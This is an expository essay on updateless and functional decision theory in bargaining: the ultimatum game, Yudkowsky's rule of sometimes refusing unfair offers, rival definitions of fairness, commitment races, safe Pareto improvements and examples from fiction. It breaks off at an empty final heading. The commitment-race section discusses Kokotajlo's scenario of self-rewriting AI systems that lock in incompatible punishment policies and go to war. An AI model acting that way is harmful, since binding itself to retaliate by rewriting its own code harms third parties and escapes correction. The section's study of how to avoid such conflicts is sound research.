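An FDT or UDT responder considers how her policy affects the offer. If the proposer can predict her policy and wants as much money as possible, he will offer the least she would accept. A policy of refusing anything below $5 therefore gets her $5.

But a policy of refusing anything below $9 gets her $9. A CDT proposer takes her policy as a fixed fact and would rather keep $1 than nothing, so he gives in. Against such a proposer, UDT tells her to take nearly everything. It gives a UDT proposer the same advice when he faces a CDT responder:

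| | CDT responder gets | UDT responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| CDT proposer | $1 | $9 |
| UDT proposer | $1 | unclear |

The last case is unclear because each player wants to commit to a policy first and have the other take it as given, but neither has an obvious way to do so.

Refusing low offers helps only if it changes what people offer. Suppose the proposer reads the responder's policy correctly with probability *r* and otherwise offers $1. A policy of refusing anything below $5 is worth *r* × $5, and a policy of accepting everything is worth $1, so refusing is better only if *r* is above 20%. If a machine picked the offers at random, the responder should accept whatever came up. Arbital makes the same point about a field that yields a poor harvest, where nobody should turn down the grain because there is too little of it.

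### A rule for people who disagree about fairness

A responder might decide that $5 is fair and refuse everything below it. If the proposer honestly thought $4.99 was fair and offered it, both would get nothing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looked for a less wasteful way to discourage unfair offers.

The example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds by two programs that can read each other's code. In each round, each program gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over all four rounds, each program gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

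Suppose the second program will cooperate in three of the four rounds, but only if the first cooperates in all four. The first program would get 9 points and the second 14. If the first refuses, they both defect and get 8 each, so it would gain a point by accepting. But if it accepted deals like this, any program that read its code would offer it nothing better.

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than one's fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. Suppose the first program's idea of a fair split is 12 points each, while the second's is 11 for the first and 13 for itself. The first should not accept 11 and 13, because that would reward the second for a self-serving idea of fairness. But they can settle on 10 and 11. The second program then gets less than the 12 it would have got under the first's split, and the first gets less than the 11 it would have got under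 the second's. Both still do better than the 8 points they would get by defecting throughout.

In the comments, Armstrong proposed giving each side what the *other* considers its fair share. The programs would then get 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another reader pointed out that each side could then reduce the other's share without losing anything itself. A spiteful agent would say that the other side deserved very little. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent who makes the deal worse for the other side also loses something.

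### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A responder in the ultimatum game can't propose a compromise, but she can accept an offer with some probability. This idea was not in the 2013 post, and Arbital describes it as a later, informal suggestion of Yudkowsky's.

Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6 for himself. If she accepts with probability 5/6, he expects 5/6 × $6 = $5, the same as from a fair offer. If she accepts slightly less often, he does slightly worse than if he had been fair. For an offer of $1 the limit is 5/9, because he would be keeping $9. In general, she should accept an offer of *q* dollars with a probability just below 5/(10 − *q*). Arbital gives one formula that does this:

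probability of accepting = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01

The exponent makes the probability a little lower than the limit, and the gap grows as the offer gets worse. The average results are:

| Offer | Chance she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
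| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

The proposer loses only a few cents by being unfair, while the responder loses much more. The proposer's small loss is still enough to deter him if he knows the responder's policy and cares only about money. If he makes a low offer by mistake, or because he honestly disagrees about what is fair, they will probably still make a deal.

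A proposer can use the same rule against a responder who has committed to refusing anything below $9. If he offers her $9 only 55% of the time and otherwise makes an offer she refuses, she expects $4.95, which is less than she would have received by accepting $5.

The responder has to refuse a $4 offer about one time in six, even though she could take the money. Causal decision theorists object to this for the same reason they object to refusing blackmail, and supporters of UDT give the same reply as in that case.

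A more practical difficulty is that the proposer may not know the responder's policy. In Arbital's example, the responder accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, so a proposer who offers her $3 expects to get $4.90. If some responders are "doves" who accept such offers 90% of the time, he expects to get $6.30 from each of them. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove and he can't tell which ones are, he does better to offer everyone $3 than $5. The other responders then have to refuse more often to deter him, which wastes more money.

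### What an honest disagreement costs

The rule still wastes money when both sides are sincere. Suppose the proposer thinks the responder's fair share is $4 and she thinks it is $5. If he always offers $4, they lose $1.68 on average. If he always gave in and offered $5, they would lose nothing, but responders would gain by exaggerating what they thought was fair.

He can do better by offering $5 in 40% of games and $4 in the rest. If she accepts $4 offers 5/6 of the time, he expects $5 and she expects $4. (This leaves out the small margins that make unfairness slightly unprofitable.) Each gets what the other thinks is fair, as in Armstrong's proposal, and they lose $1 on average. Because they disagree by $1 about what is fair, they cannot lose less than this unless one of them gets more than the other thinks is fair.

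According to Arbital, Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can avoid all waste without giving people a reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky's rule allows some waste so that people have no reason to lie.

### What counts as fair

The rule requires the responder to know what a fair offer is, but neither FDT nor UDT defines one. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the idea, but it too starts by giving each player a set of outcomes that the player regards as fair. According to Arbital, nobody has derived the rule from first principles.

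One argument for $5 uses the Shapley value, which pays each person the average amount they add to a group when its members join in random order. Neither player can get any of the $10 without the other, so whoever joins second adds all of it. Each player joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets $5.

Other definitions also give $5 in the plain game but disagree in slightly different ones. Demuynck (2026) sets out two of the best known in *Bargaining Solutions*. Both start from the payoffs that the two sides would get if they failed to agree:

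- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over those payoffs.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could possibly get, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose the experimenter won't let the responder receive more than $6, and each player's utility is simply the money they get. The Nash solution is still $5 each, because 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest product available. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the proposer gets $6.25 and the responder gets $3.75. Each player gets 62.5% of the most they could have received, which is $10 for the proposer and $6 for the responder.

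Both solutions avoid waste, treat players in identical positions alike, and give the same answer whatever scale is used to measure each player's utility. The $6 limit doesn't affect the Nash solution, which stays the same when deals the players would not have chosen are ruled out. But it reduces the responder's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it lowers the most she could get.

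Both positions are reasonable, so two people could easily disagree. If the proposer offers $3.75 and the responder thinks $5 is fair, she should accept slightly less than 80% of the time. He then expects about $5 and she expects about $3, so together they lose about $2.

People may also choose the definition of fairness that suits them. Nalebuff (2019) describes negotiating how to divide a saving of $5 million with a partner 2,000 times larger, and notes that when two views of a deal conflict, each side picks the one that favours it. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norms a society could most easily sustain. The answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on how one assumes people can depart from the norm. So even considering what works in practice may not narrow the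 choice to one definition.

### A solution that resists threats

Some definitions of a fair division reward people for being able to hurt each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* discusses one that starts from a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

For example, suppose a factory owner can run his plant dirty, which is worth $40 to him and nothing to his neighbour, or clean, which is worth $30 to him and $50 to her. Running it clean is worth $40 more in total, and she can pay him to do it. If they split that gain equally, he ends up with $60 and she ends up with $20. Now suppose he could also dump waste in her garden, which would cost him nothing and cost her $100. Without a deal, he would run the plant dirty and dump the waste, leaving him with $40 and her with −$100. Running the plant clean without dumping is now a gain of $140,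 and splitting it equally gives him $110 and leaves her with a loss of $30.

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong proposed the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction") to avoid this. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. Pick one player at random to go first.
2. The first player chooses an act and claims as much as possible, but must leave the second player at least what the second player could get by responding selfishly.
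3. The second player gets the rest of the largest total that they could reach together.
4. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what he or she gets in the two possible orders.

The factory owner can get $40 by running the plant selfishly, so his neighbour pays him $10 to run it cleanly and each ends up with $40. The option of dumping waste makes no difference, because he gains nothing from it himself.

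The ROSE solution gives a third answer to the ultimatum game with the $6 limit by averaging the two players' favourite deals. The proposer's favourite gives him all $10, and the responder's gives her $6 and him $4, so the average is $7 for him and $3 for her.

Under the ROSE value, players gain nothing by acquiring the ability to hurt someone regardless of what that person does. But its inventor acknowledged that players can still gain from conditional threats, such as a threat to hurt someone only if they refuse a demand. Mechanical blackmail is one such threat. The basic version also assumes that the players can pay each other and that money measures everybody's utility. Extending it to other games can produce several solutions, and the players would then have to bargain over which to use.

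One reader objected that the ROSE value would ruin an honest baker. Once he has baked a loaf, he can only sell it or throw it away, so a customer would owe him about a cent. To avoid this, he would have to agree on a price with her before baking. If one instead describes the sale as a bargain that needs both people's consent, the ROSE solution puts the price halfway between what the loaf is worth to each of them. Two people who accept the ROSE solution can therefore still disagree about which game they are playing.

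### What people do

People do not play the ultimatum game as CDT recommends. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* summarises several meta-analyses and reports that experiments across societies consistently fail to find the subgame-perfect result. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* (2022) reports that most proposers offer 40–50% of the money and that responders tend to refuse offers below 30%.

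Arbital gives acceptance rates from one experiment, which are much lower than those under Yudkowsky's rule:

| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule accepts | People accepted | Proposer's average from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

A proposer who offered these people $1 made $3 less on average than if he had offered $5. Under the rule, he would have made 3 cents less. Arbital suggests that harsher refusals may make sense when some other people are doves. However, people who scored well on a test of careful reasoning accepted $4 offers 92% of the time. A proposer could expect $5.52 from offering them $4 and only $4.95 from offering them $5, so it paid to be slightly unfair to them.

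Arbital argues that people behave somewhat like agents who understand one another's reasoning. Its best evidence is that responders are much more likely to accept $2 if they know the proposer could not have offered more. A UDT responder would accept for the same reason, since refusing could not have produced a better offer. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes would not explain the difference in acceptance rates.

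But other explanations do. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) describes several theories of why people refuse. They may want to punish bad behaviour, prefer equal outcomes, or be too angry to act in their own interest. Such anger could have evolved because it makes others treat them fairly. A wish to punish bad behaviour explains why people forgive a proposer who had no choice. It would also explain why responders refuse much less often when they think they are playing a computer, as *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024) reports. A CDT agent with the same wish would refuse low offers, just as a proud CDT agent refuses blackmail.

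The experiments are also a poor test of UDT because a proposer usually knows nothing about the individual responder. He may expect people in general to refuse low offers, but one responder's policy does not change that expectation. A UDT responder who cared only about money and did not think other people's decisions depended on the same reasoning as hers would therefore accept $1.

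## Chicken between updateless agents: the problem of competing commitments

When two UDT agents play the ultimatum game, each would like to settle on a policy first and have the other adapt to it. The same problem arises in a simpler game, Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Her payoff comes first:

| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
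| She swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| She goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, a driver's best response is to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one where they go straight. In a third equilibrium, each goes straight half the time, so they crash in a quarter of games and average 2 points each.

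An FDT agent who knew that the other driver was her exact twin would swerve, because he would do whatever she did, and they each get 3 if both swerve but 0 if both go straight. If instead he will predict her policy and adapt to it, she should go straight whatever he does. He then swerves and she gets 4, much as the baron wins by exploiting how the countess chooses. But he may be reasoning the same way about her, and if both go straight, they each get 0.

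Suppose each driver can either commit to going straight or stay responsive. A responsive driver swerves if the other has committed, and two responsive drivers both swerve. Let *q* be the probability that the other driver is responsive.

- Committing is worth *q* × 4 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 4*q*.
- Staying responsive is worth *q* × 3 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 + 2*q*.

Committing is better if *q* is above 1/2. If both drivers put *q* at 0.6, each expects 2.4 from committing and 2.2 from staying responsive, so both commit and they crash.

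### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can happen to any agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any credible threat. When two of them play Chicken, whoever throws out the steering wheel first wins, so each has a reason to commit as early as possible, even before thinking carefully about whether the commitment is wise.

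Learning about an opponent can hurt an agent like this. A driver who sees that her opponent has thrown out his steering wheel will swerve and get a payoff of 1. If he had known that she couldn't see him, he would have had no reason to throw it out. Thinking about what he is likely to do can hurt her in the same way. She may conclude that he will commit, and if he can foresee that she will then swerve, he will commit. She may therefore prefer to commit before she has thought about him at all.

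Moving first therefore need not mean deciding earlier. Suppose she chooses her policy on Monday without considering him, while he chose his on Sunday by predicting hers. She still moved first in the race, because he adapted his policy to hers.

Becoming updateless means making a great many commitments at once. A UDT agent's policy covers every threat, offer and commitment she might meet, and she chooses it using her prior. If she adopts UDT early, she gets the advantage of moving first in all those situations, but she relies on beliefs she held before she had thought about most of them. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and is now glad to have had no way to make that resolution binding. A friend of Kokotajlo's was similarly lucky that, as a toddler, she could not commit to her threat to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy.

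Kokotajlo's main worry is about AI systems that can rewrite themselves. Two of them might each decide, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Years later they meet and go to war. Even a small disagreement about the threshold can make their demands incompatible. In the ultimatum game with a $6 limit on the responder's share, a responder who insisted on the Nash solution and a proposer who insisted on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would together demand $11.25 when only $10 is available.

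People seldom get into such fights, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is very reassuring about AIs. A person can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI might do it by altering its code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation.

### Whether sane agents would race

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. In the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky would treat a committed unfair demand like any other unfair offer, so making the demand earlier would gain nothing. In Chicken, a driver could likewise swerve slightly less than three-quarters of the time against a committed opponent. The opponent would then expect slightly less than the 3 he would get if both swerved. If he commits anyway, the driver averages about 0.75 instead of the 1 she would get by always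 swerving.

Kokotajlo accepts that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well. But an expert asked for a theory of rationality will offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory, and an early AI might follow one of them. Dai's doubt was more basic, since he did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory, even informally, after thinking about the problem on and off since 2009. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he could not solve, and said he had only been describing what a solution would have to be like.

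The most serious answer is that the other driver may have committed before he knew her policy, for the same reason that she wanted to settle hers early. Committing would have been foolish if he had known that she would resist. But suppose he thought there was a 10% chance that she would always give way to a committed driver and a 90% chance that she would do so three-quarters of the time. His expected payoff from committing was then 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1, compared with 3 if both swerved. Committing was reasonable given what he believed, but because she in fact gives way only three-quarters of the time, they crash a quarter of the time.

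### Soto's trade-off between learning and firmness

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that no decision theory will remove the problem entirely. If a driver lets her choice depend on what she learns about her opponent, she can always avoid a crash, but he can exploit her by committing to drive straight. If she commits to drive straight whatever she learns, he can't exploit her this way, but she will crash into any opponent who has made the same commitment.

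Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to fear information, because she can respond to it in whatever way her past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that a UDT agent can learn that her opponent has committed and still go straight. But she has to use her prior to decide beforehand whether news of his commitment should change what she does. If she waited until she knew more about him, her decision would depend on what she had learned, and he could take advantage of that.

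Two agents with different priors may decide differently, although both follow UDT perfectly. In the game above, a driver who puts *q* at 0.4 values committing at 1.6 and staying responsive at 1.8, so she stays responsive. The results are:

| Her estimate of *q* | His estimate of *q* | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | both stay responsive | 3, 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | she commits and he gives way | 4, 1 |
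| 0.6 | 0.6 | both commit | 0, 0 |

Even very intelligent agents may not be able to solve the problem of competing commitments. Soto argues that intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays the same, such as beating a human at Go, whereas beating a copy of oneself does not get easier as one improves. Bargaining may be similar, since more intelligent agents will find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

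One reader suggested being updateless about observations but always updating on the results of one's own calculations, so that an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto would be happy to do this if everyone else did, but an agent that keeps thinking can lose to one that stopped early and committed. Another reader concluded that the problem comes from game theory, not updatelessness, and that problems with several players will never reduce to problems with one. This is consistent with the scope of Demski's claim that UDT is optimal by its own prior, which covers only single-agent decision trees.

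Soto's argument rules out a solution that works for every prior, but it doesn't establish how often agents would crash. Soto thinks that most thinking about other agents is probably safe in practice, and that agents may learn to recognise which kinds are safe. The danger is greatest for an agent that commits before it has learned this.

### Revising a prior that left something out

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a partial remedy for agents who committed too early. It applies when an agent later thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her.

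In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a perfect predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she gives way to him, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor goes straight only if he foresees that she will give way. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. If *c* is the prior probability that he is crazy, a policy of never giving way is worth −10*c*. Giving way is worth −1, since both kinds of predictor will then go straight. If *c* is below 10%, she should therefore never give way.

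Suppose she has never considered crazy predictors, so she plans to go straight. Then she sees him go straight, which she thought impossible, and realises that he may be crazy. A closed-minded agent would keep to her plan, but an open-minded one asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. If her answer is 50%, the policy of never giving way was worth −5 all along, so she swerves. She has replaced her prior with one that includes crazy predictors, but she has not updated on seeing him go straight, because she still evaluates whole policies from the starting point.

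A normal predictor can exploit this. He foresees that if he goes straight, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he goes straight. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would get 0. She could avoid this by refusing to revise her plan whenever doing so would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into predictors who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy by her revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They think following the best policy matters more, which is reasonable if one trusts the revised prior.

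Their proposal assumes she has a way to assign probabilities to possibilities she has just thought of. It also doesn't help an agent who considered crazy predictors from the start but badly misjudged how common they were. They acknowledge that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make herself closed-minded, for instance if other agents found a fixed policy easier to predict.

### Programs that can read each other

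Each driver can also make her commitment depend on the other's. Suppose each chooses a program to drive for her, and the programs can read each other's code. Two programs like FairBot could then each prove that the other will swerve. This works only if both drivers choose such programs.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example of how competing commitments can prevent agreement. Two people send AI assistants, programs that can read each other perfectly, to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person thinks the other has probably sent a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives in to any program that can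 never yield. The best reply to such a program is one that can never yield, so both people send one. Neither program has any instruction to act on what it reads in the other, and the two people don't meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step in which the programs can renegotiate:

1. Each program contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have sent.
2. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
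3. If both can, they work out what their defaults would do against each other.
4. If that result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Here both might name slot 3, so that each person gets 1 instead of 0. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that never leaves anyone worse off and sometimes leaves someone better off, however the players would otherwise have played. Each person has a reason to allow renegotiation if the others do not punish her for it, that is, if they treat her program just as they would have treated its default.

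The players still have to agree on an improvement, which could restart the original quarrel. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and the programs pick an outcome from the overlap. Assuming also that nobody punishes small additions to these sets, they prove that players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them at least her worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In Chicken, each player's worst efficient payoff is 1, so two drivers who would have crashed would each do at least as well as if they had given way.

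However, the guarantee takes the default programs as given. If drivers expected renegotiation to turn a crash into a result worth 1 to each, committing would be worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, which is more than the 1 + 2*q* from staying responsive whenever *q* is above zero. Drivers who would both have swerved and got 3 might now both commit and get as little as 1. A sensible partner would agree to renegotiate only if the prospect of renegotiation had not raised the other side's demands, and researchers have not settled how to define or check that condition.

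### Safer games with the same incentives

In the earlier work, safe Pareto improvements are meant to make conflict less harmful without changing anyone's incentives. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published it a year later under the name "surrogate goals". An agent with a surrogate goal comes to care about something otherwise worthless, so that people who want to threaten her will threaten that instead. If somebody carries out the threat, little of real value is lost. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a more general theory in 2022. In one example, two countries that would have gone to war over a territory hold a lottery for it instead, and each country has the same chance of winning the lottery as it had of winning the war.

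Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study a version of this that they call a token game. Each driver writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they have already agreed what they will do for each pair of words. If the incentives are the same as in the original game and every result is at least as good for both drivers as the corresponding original one, they should write down what they would have done on the road and be better off for it.

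The incentives stay the same if the agreement only rescales or shifts each player's payoffs. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example in which each driver gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver also has an option that gives the first driver 8 and herself nothing. She would never choose it unprompted, but it gives them more to share through side payments. They can then replace every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5, which raises the crash payoff from −9 to −2. This doesn't make going straight more tempting, because it halves both the gain from going straight against someone who swerves (from 2 to 1) and the loss from going straight against someone who also goes straight (from 10 to 5).

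The Chicken game at the start of this discussion has no such generous option, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorems imply that neither a token game nor side payments can safely improve it. When both drivers swerve, they already get 6 points in total, the highest total available, so their payoffs of 3 cannot change. Any rescaling that raised the 0 and the 1 would then lower the 4.

Their solution is to bring in an outsider. The drivers agree that they will both really swerve, whatever they write, and use payments to give each other what the original game would have given them. Anything left over goes to whoever holds a ticket, which they sell to an outside bettor beforehand. If each driver is equally likely to write either word, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2 points on average. Suppose it sells for that, and they split the price:

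| What they write | Original payoffs | Ticket pays | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 0 | 4, 4 |
| One "straight", one "swerve" | 4, 1 | 1 | 5, 2 |
| Both "straight" | 0, 0 | 6 | 1, 1 |

Each driver gets 1 more in every case, so neither has a new reason to write "straight". Nobody crashes, and their average rises from 2 to 3.

Unlike the rule for refusing unfair offers, this scheme doesn't require the drivers to agree on what is fair or to predict each other. But they must be able to make binding agreements and pay each other in something both value equally, and the bettor must be unable to influence what they write. They must also make the agreement before either has made any other commitment, so the scheme can't help drivers who have already thrown out their steering wheels. They still have to choose among the available improvements. In tests on 350,000 random two-player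 games, side payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but tended to give the players more room to disagree about which one to choose.

### Commitments that people can afford to break

Economists have long studied bargainers who try to bind themselves. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits Thomas Schelling with first explaining, in 1956, how a bargainer can gain by limiting her own options. In most economic models of such bargaining, a commitment is a demand that carries a penalty if withdrawn. For example, a union leader who has publicly promised members a 5% raise will lose face by accepting 3%.

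Such commitments can still lead to conflict. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which neither side knows how much the other would lose by backing down. The two sides may fail to agree, and if large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, bargainers can commit because they would lose something by conceding, and the size of that loss depends on what they have demanded. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, where familiarity means ruling out equilibria that both sides would want to renegotiate. As the loss from conceding becomes extremely large, the model predicts a single division, the Kalai solution, which gives the two sides the largest possible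 gains in a fixed proportion. If the proportion is one to one and a crash counts as failing to agree, this solution gives each driver 3 in Chicken. There are also equilibria with delay, in which the two sides adjust their demands gradually.

This is some evidence that competing commitments need not end in disaster, even when they are very strong. But Dutta's bargainers can always concede if they accept a penalty, and they agree immediately only if they know each other well. An AI that has rewritten itself to punish bullies may be unable to concede at all, and it may have made that change before it knew the other side existed.

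Bargainers who deal with each other repeatedly can also fall back on an earlier division. In Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), two players divide a sum in every period, and each can stay flexible or pay to commit to a demand. Incompatible demands destroy that period's sum. If both players stay flexible, they repeat the division from the most recent period that had no conflict. Pei proves that when the players are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which they make fair demands in almost every period. Kokotajlo's two AI systems commit before they have met, so they have no earlier division to repeat.

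## Stories about predictors and commitments: what fiction shows about these theories

Most of the problems in this debate are very short stories, and a few come from longer ones. A longer story can show what a decision problem leaves out, such as how the other side came to know the agent's policy and what it feels like to carry that policy out. It can make an odd rule seem natural or make readers doubt that anyone could live by it, but the author decides who wins.

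Yudkowsky, who writes fiction himself, warned against treating stories as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He objected to people who responded to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*. They didn't believe the film, but they treated it as a historical precedent. A story follows a single line of events, so its author can't assign probabilities to several alternatives. Yudkowsky once caught himself making the same mistake. Someone had cited a feeble character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would not add much to intelligence. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional and so was at most weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

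A thought experiment is less open to this charge than a forecast. Nobody offers the Bomb case as evidence that such predictors exist, and MacAskill can stipulate any details as long as readers can work out what each theory recommends. The warning applies once someone draws a conclusion about the world, for example that blackmailers leave alone anyone who refuses to pay, because a novelist can make every blackmailer in a book behave that way.

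### Ulysses, Samarra and the doomsday machine

In the *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and live, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he signals them to untie him, and they tie him tighter.

Ulysses having himself tied to the mast is the standard example of precommitment, and it needs no new decision theory. CDT recommends the ropes because they will keep him on the ship. UDT might not be a substitute for them. It governs how an agent treats what she has learned, but the song changes what Ulysses wants, and a UDT agent whose goals had changed might pursue the new ones. The story also has no predictor. The Sirens sing whether or not he can resist, so a disposition to resist would not benefit him in advance, whereas the hitchhiker's disposition to pay gets her the ride.

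Death in Damascus comes from an old tale that Somerset Maugham retold in 1933 as "The Appointment in Samarra". A servant meets Death in the market at Baghdad, thinks she is threatening him, and flees to Samarra on his master's horse. The master asks Death why she threatened the man. She says she was only surprised to see him in Baghdad, because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra.

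Maugham doesn't say whether the servant would have lived if he had stayed in Baghdad, which is the question CDT and FDT disagree about. He can leave it open because the servant makes only one journey. If Death had to be in Samarra that night whatever the servant did, staying would have saved him. If he was fated to die wherever he was, his choice made no difference to whether he died. The tale matches Gibbard and Harper's problem only if Death chose Samarra because she foresaw the ride, in which case she would have gone to Baghdad if he had stayed.

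The servant also knows nothing about Death's plans, so he has no reason to turn his horse around. A CDT agent in the formal problem can't settle on a city because she knows Death has predicted her choice.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador reveals his country's doomsday machine only after the bombers are on their way. Strangelove, the president's adviser, objects that such a machine is pointless if it is a secret. The ambassador says that the premier loves surprises and planned to announce it on Monday. One bomber gets through and the machine goes off.

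In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer can work out the agent's policy without being told. Nobody in the film can do that, so a commitment cannot deter anyone until somebody announces it. UDT would not recommend a secret policy of retaliation, because such a policy deters only people who can take it into account. An announced machine could still be a bad idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 1% but make any attack a hundred times worse. The machine would then make the expected harm ten times greater. The remaining attacks would come from people like the general, who may not be weighing the consequences.

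### Dath ilan

*Planecrash*, also titled *Project Lawful*, is a much longer attempt to imagine people who live by theories like FDT. Yudkowsky and a co-author who writes as lintamande published it as forum posts totaling about 1.8 million words. In *Review: Planecrash*, L Rudolf L (2024) calls it the most explicit statement of Yudkowsky's philosophy.

Its hero, Keltham, is a rather selfish young man from dath ilan, an alternative Earth where people hardly ever fail to coordinate. He dies in a plane crash and wakes up in Cheliax, a poor medieval country ruled by Hell. The government hides this from him and surrounds him with agents, who try to learn as much as they can before he finds out. He gives them lectures, and *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful* lists about eighteen, on subjects including negotiation, utility, governance and cooperation.

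Dath ilan's children learn about fairness by playing the ultimatum game for 12 jellychips. Older children then teach them Yudkowsky's rule of accepting unfair offers only some of the time.

In the next game, two children have to solve a puzzle together before they can divide the jellychips, and the puzzle is sometimes much harder for one of them. One child suggests that each should report how hard they worked, and that they should divide the jellychips in that ratio. This rewards exaggeration, and it also differs from the Shapley value. Suppose there are 12 jellychips, and one child's effort is equivalent to losing 3 of them and the other's to losing 1. The ratio gives them 9 and 3. Since neither can solve the puzzle alone, the Shapley value compensates both for their effort and splits the remaining 8 equally, which gives them 7 and 5. An even split would ignore effort, but nobody could gain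 by lying about it.

The children still disagree about what is fair, but they stop shouting. A child whose offer is refused knows that the other is only following the rule, and doesn't take the refusal as a punishment. Some offer an extra jellychip to be safe, and sometimes the other child tosses it back. The rule's formula doesn't include these reactions, but they affect whether people could use the rule, since real responders may refuse low offers out of anger. The children are calm because the story was written that way, so their calm isn't evidence of how real people would react.

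In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a reader reports trying something similar at work. The reader, who runs a risk analytics team, told the company how likely they would be to stay after each possible performance grade, with a 90% chance for an average grade. They received an average grade, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. A roll that meant leaving a job they might have preferred to keep would have been a harder test.

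### Threats in two worlds

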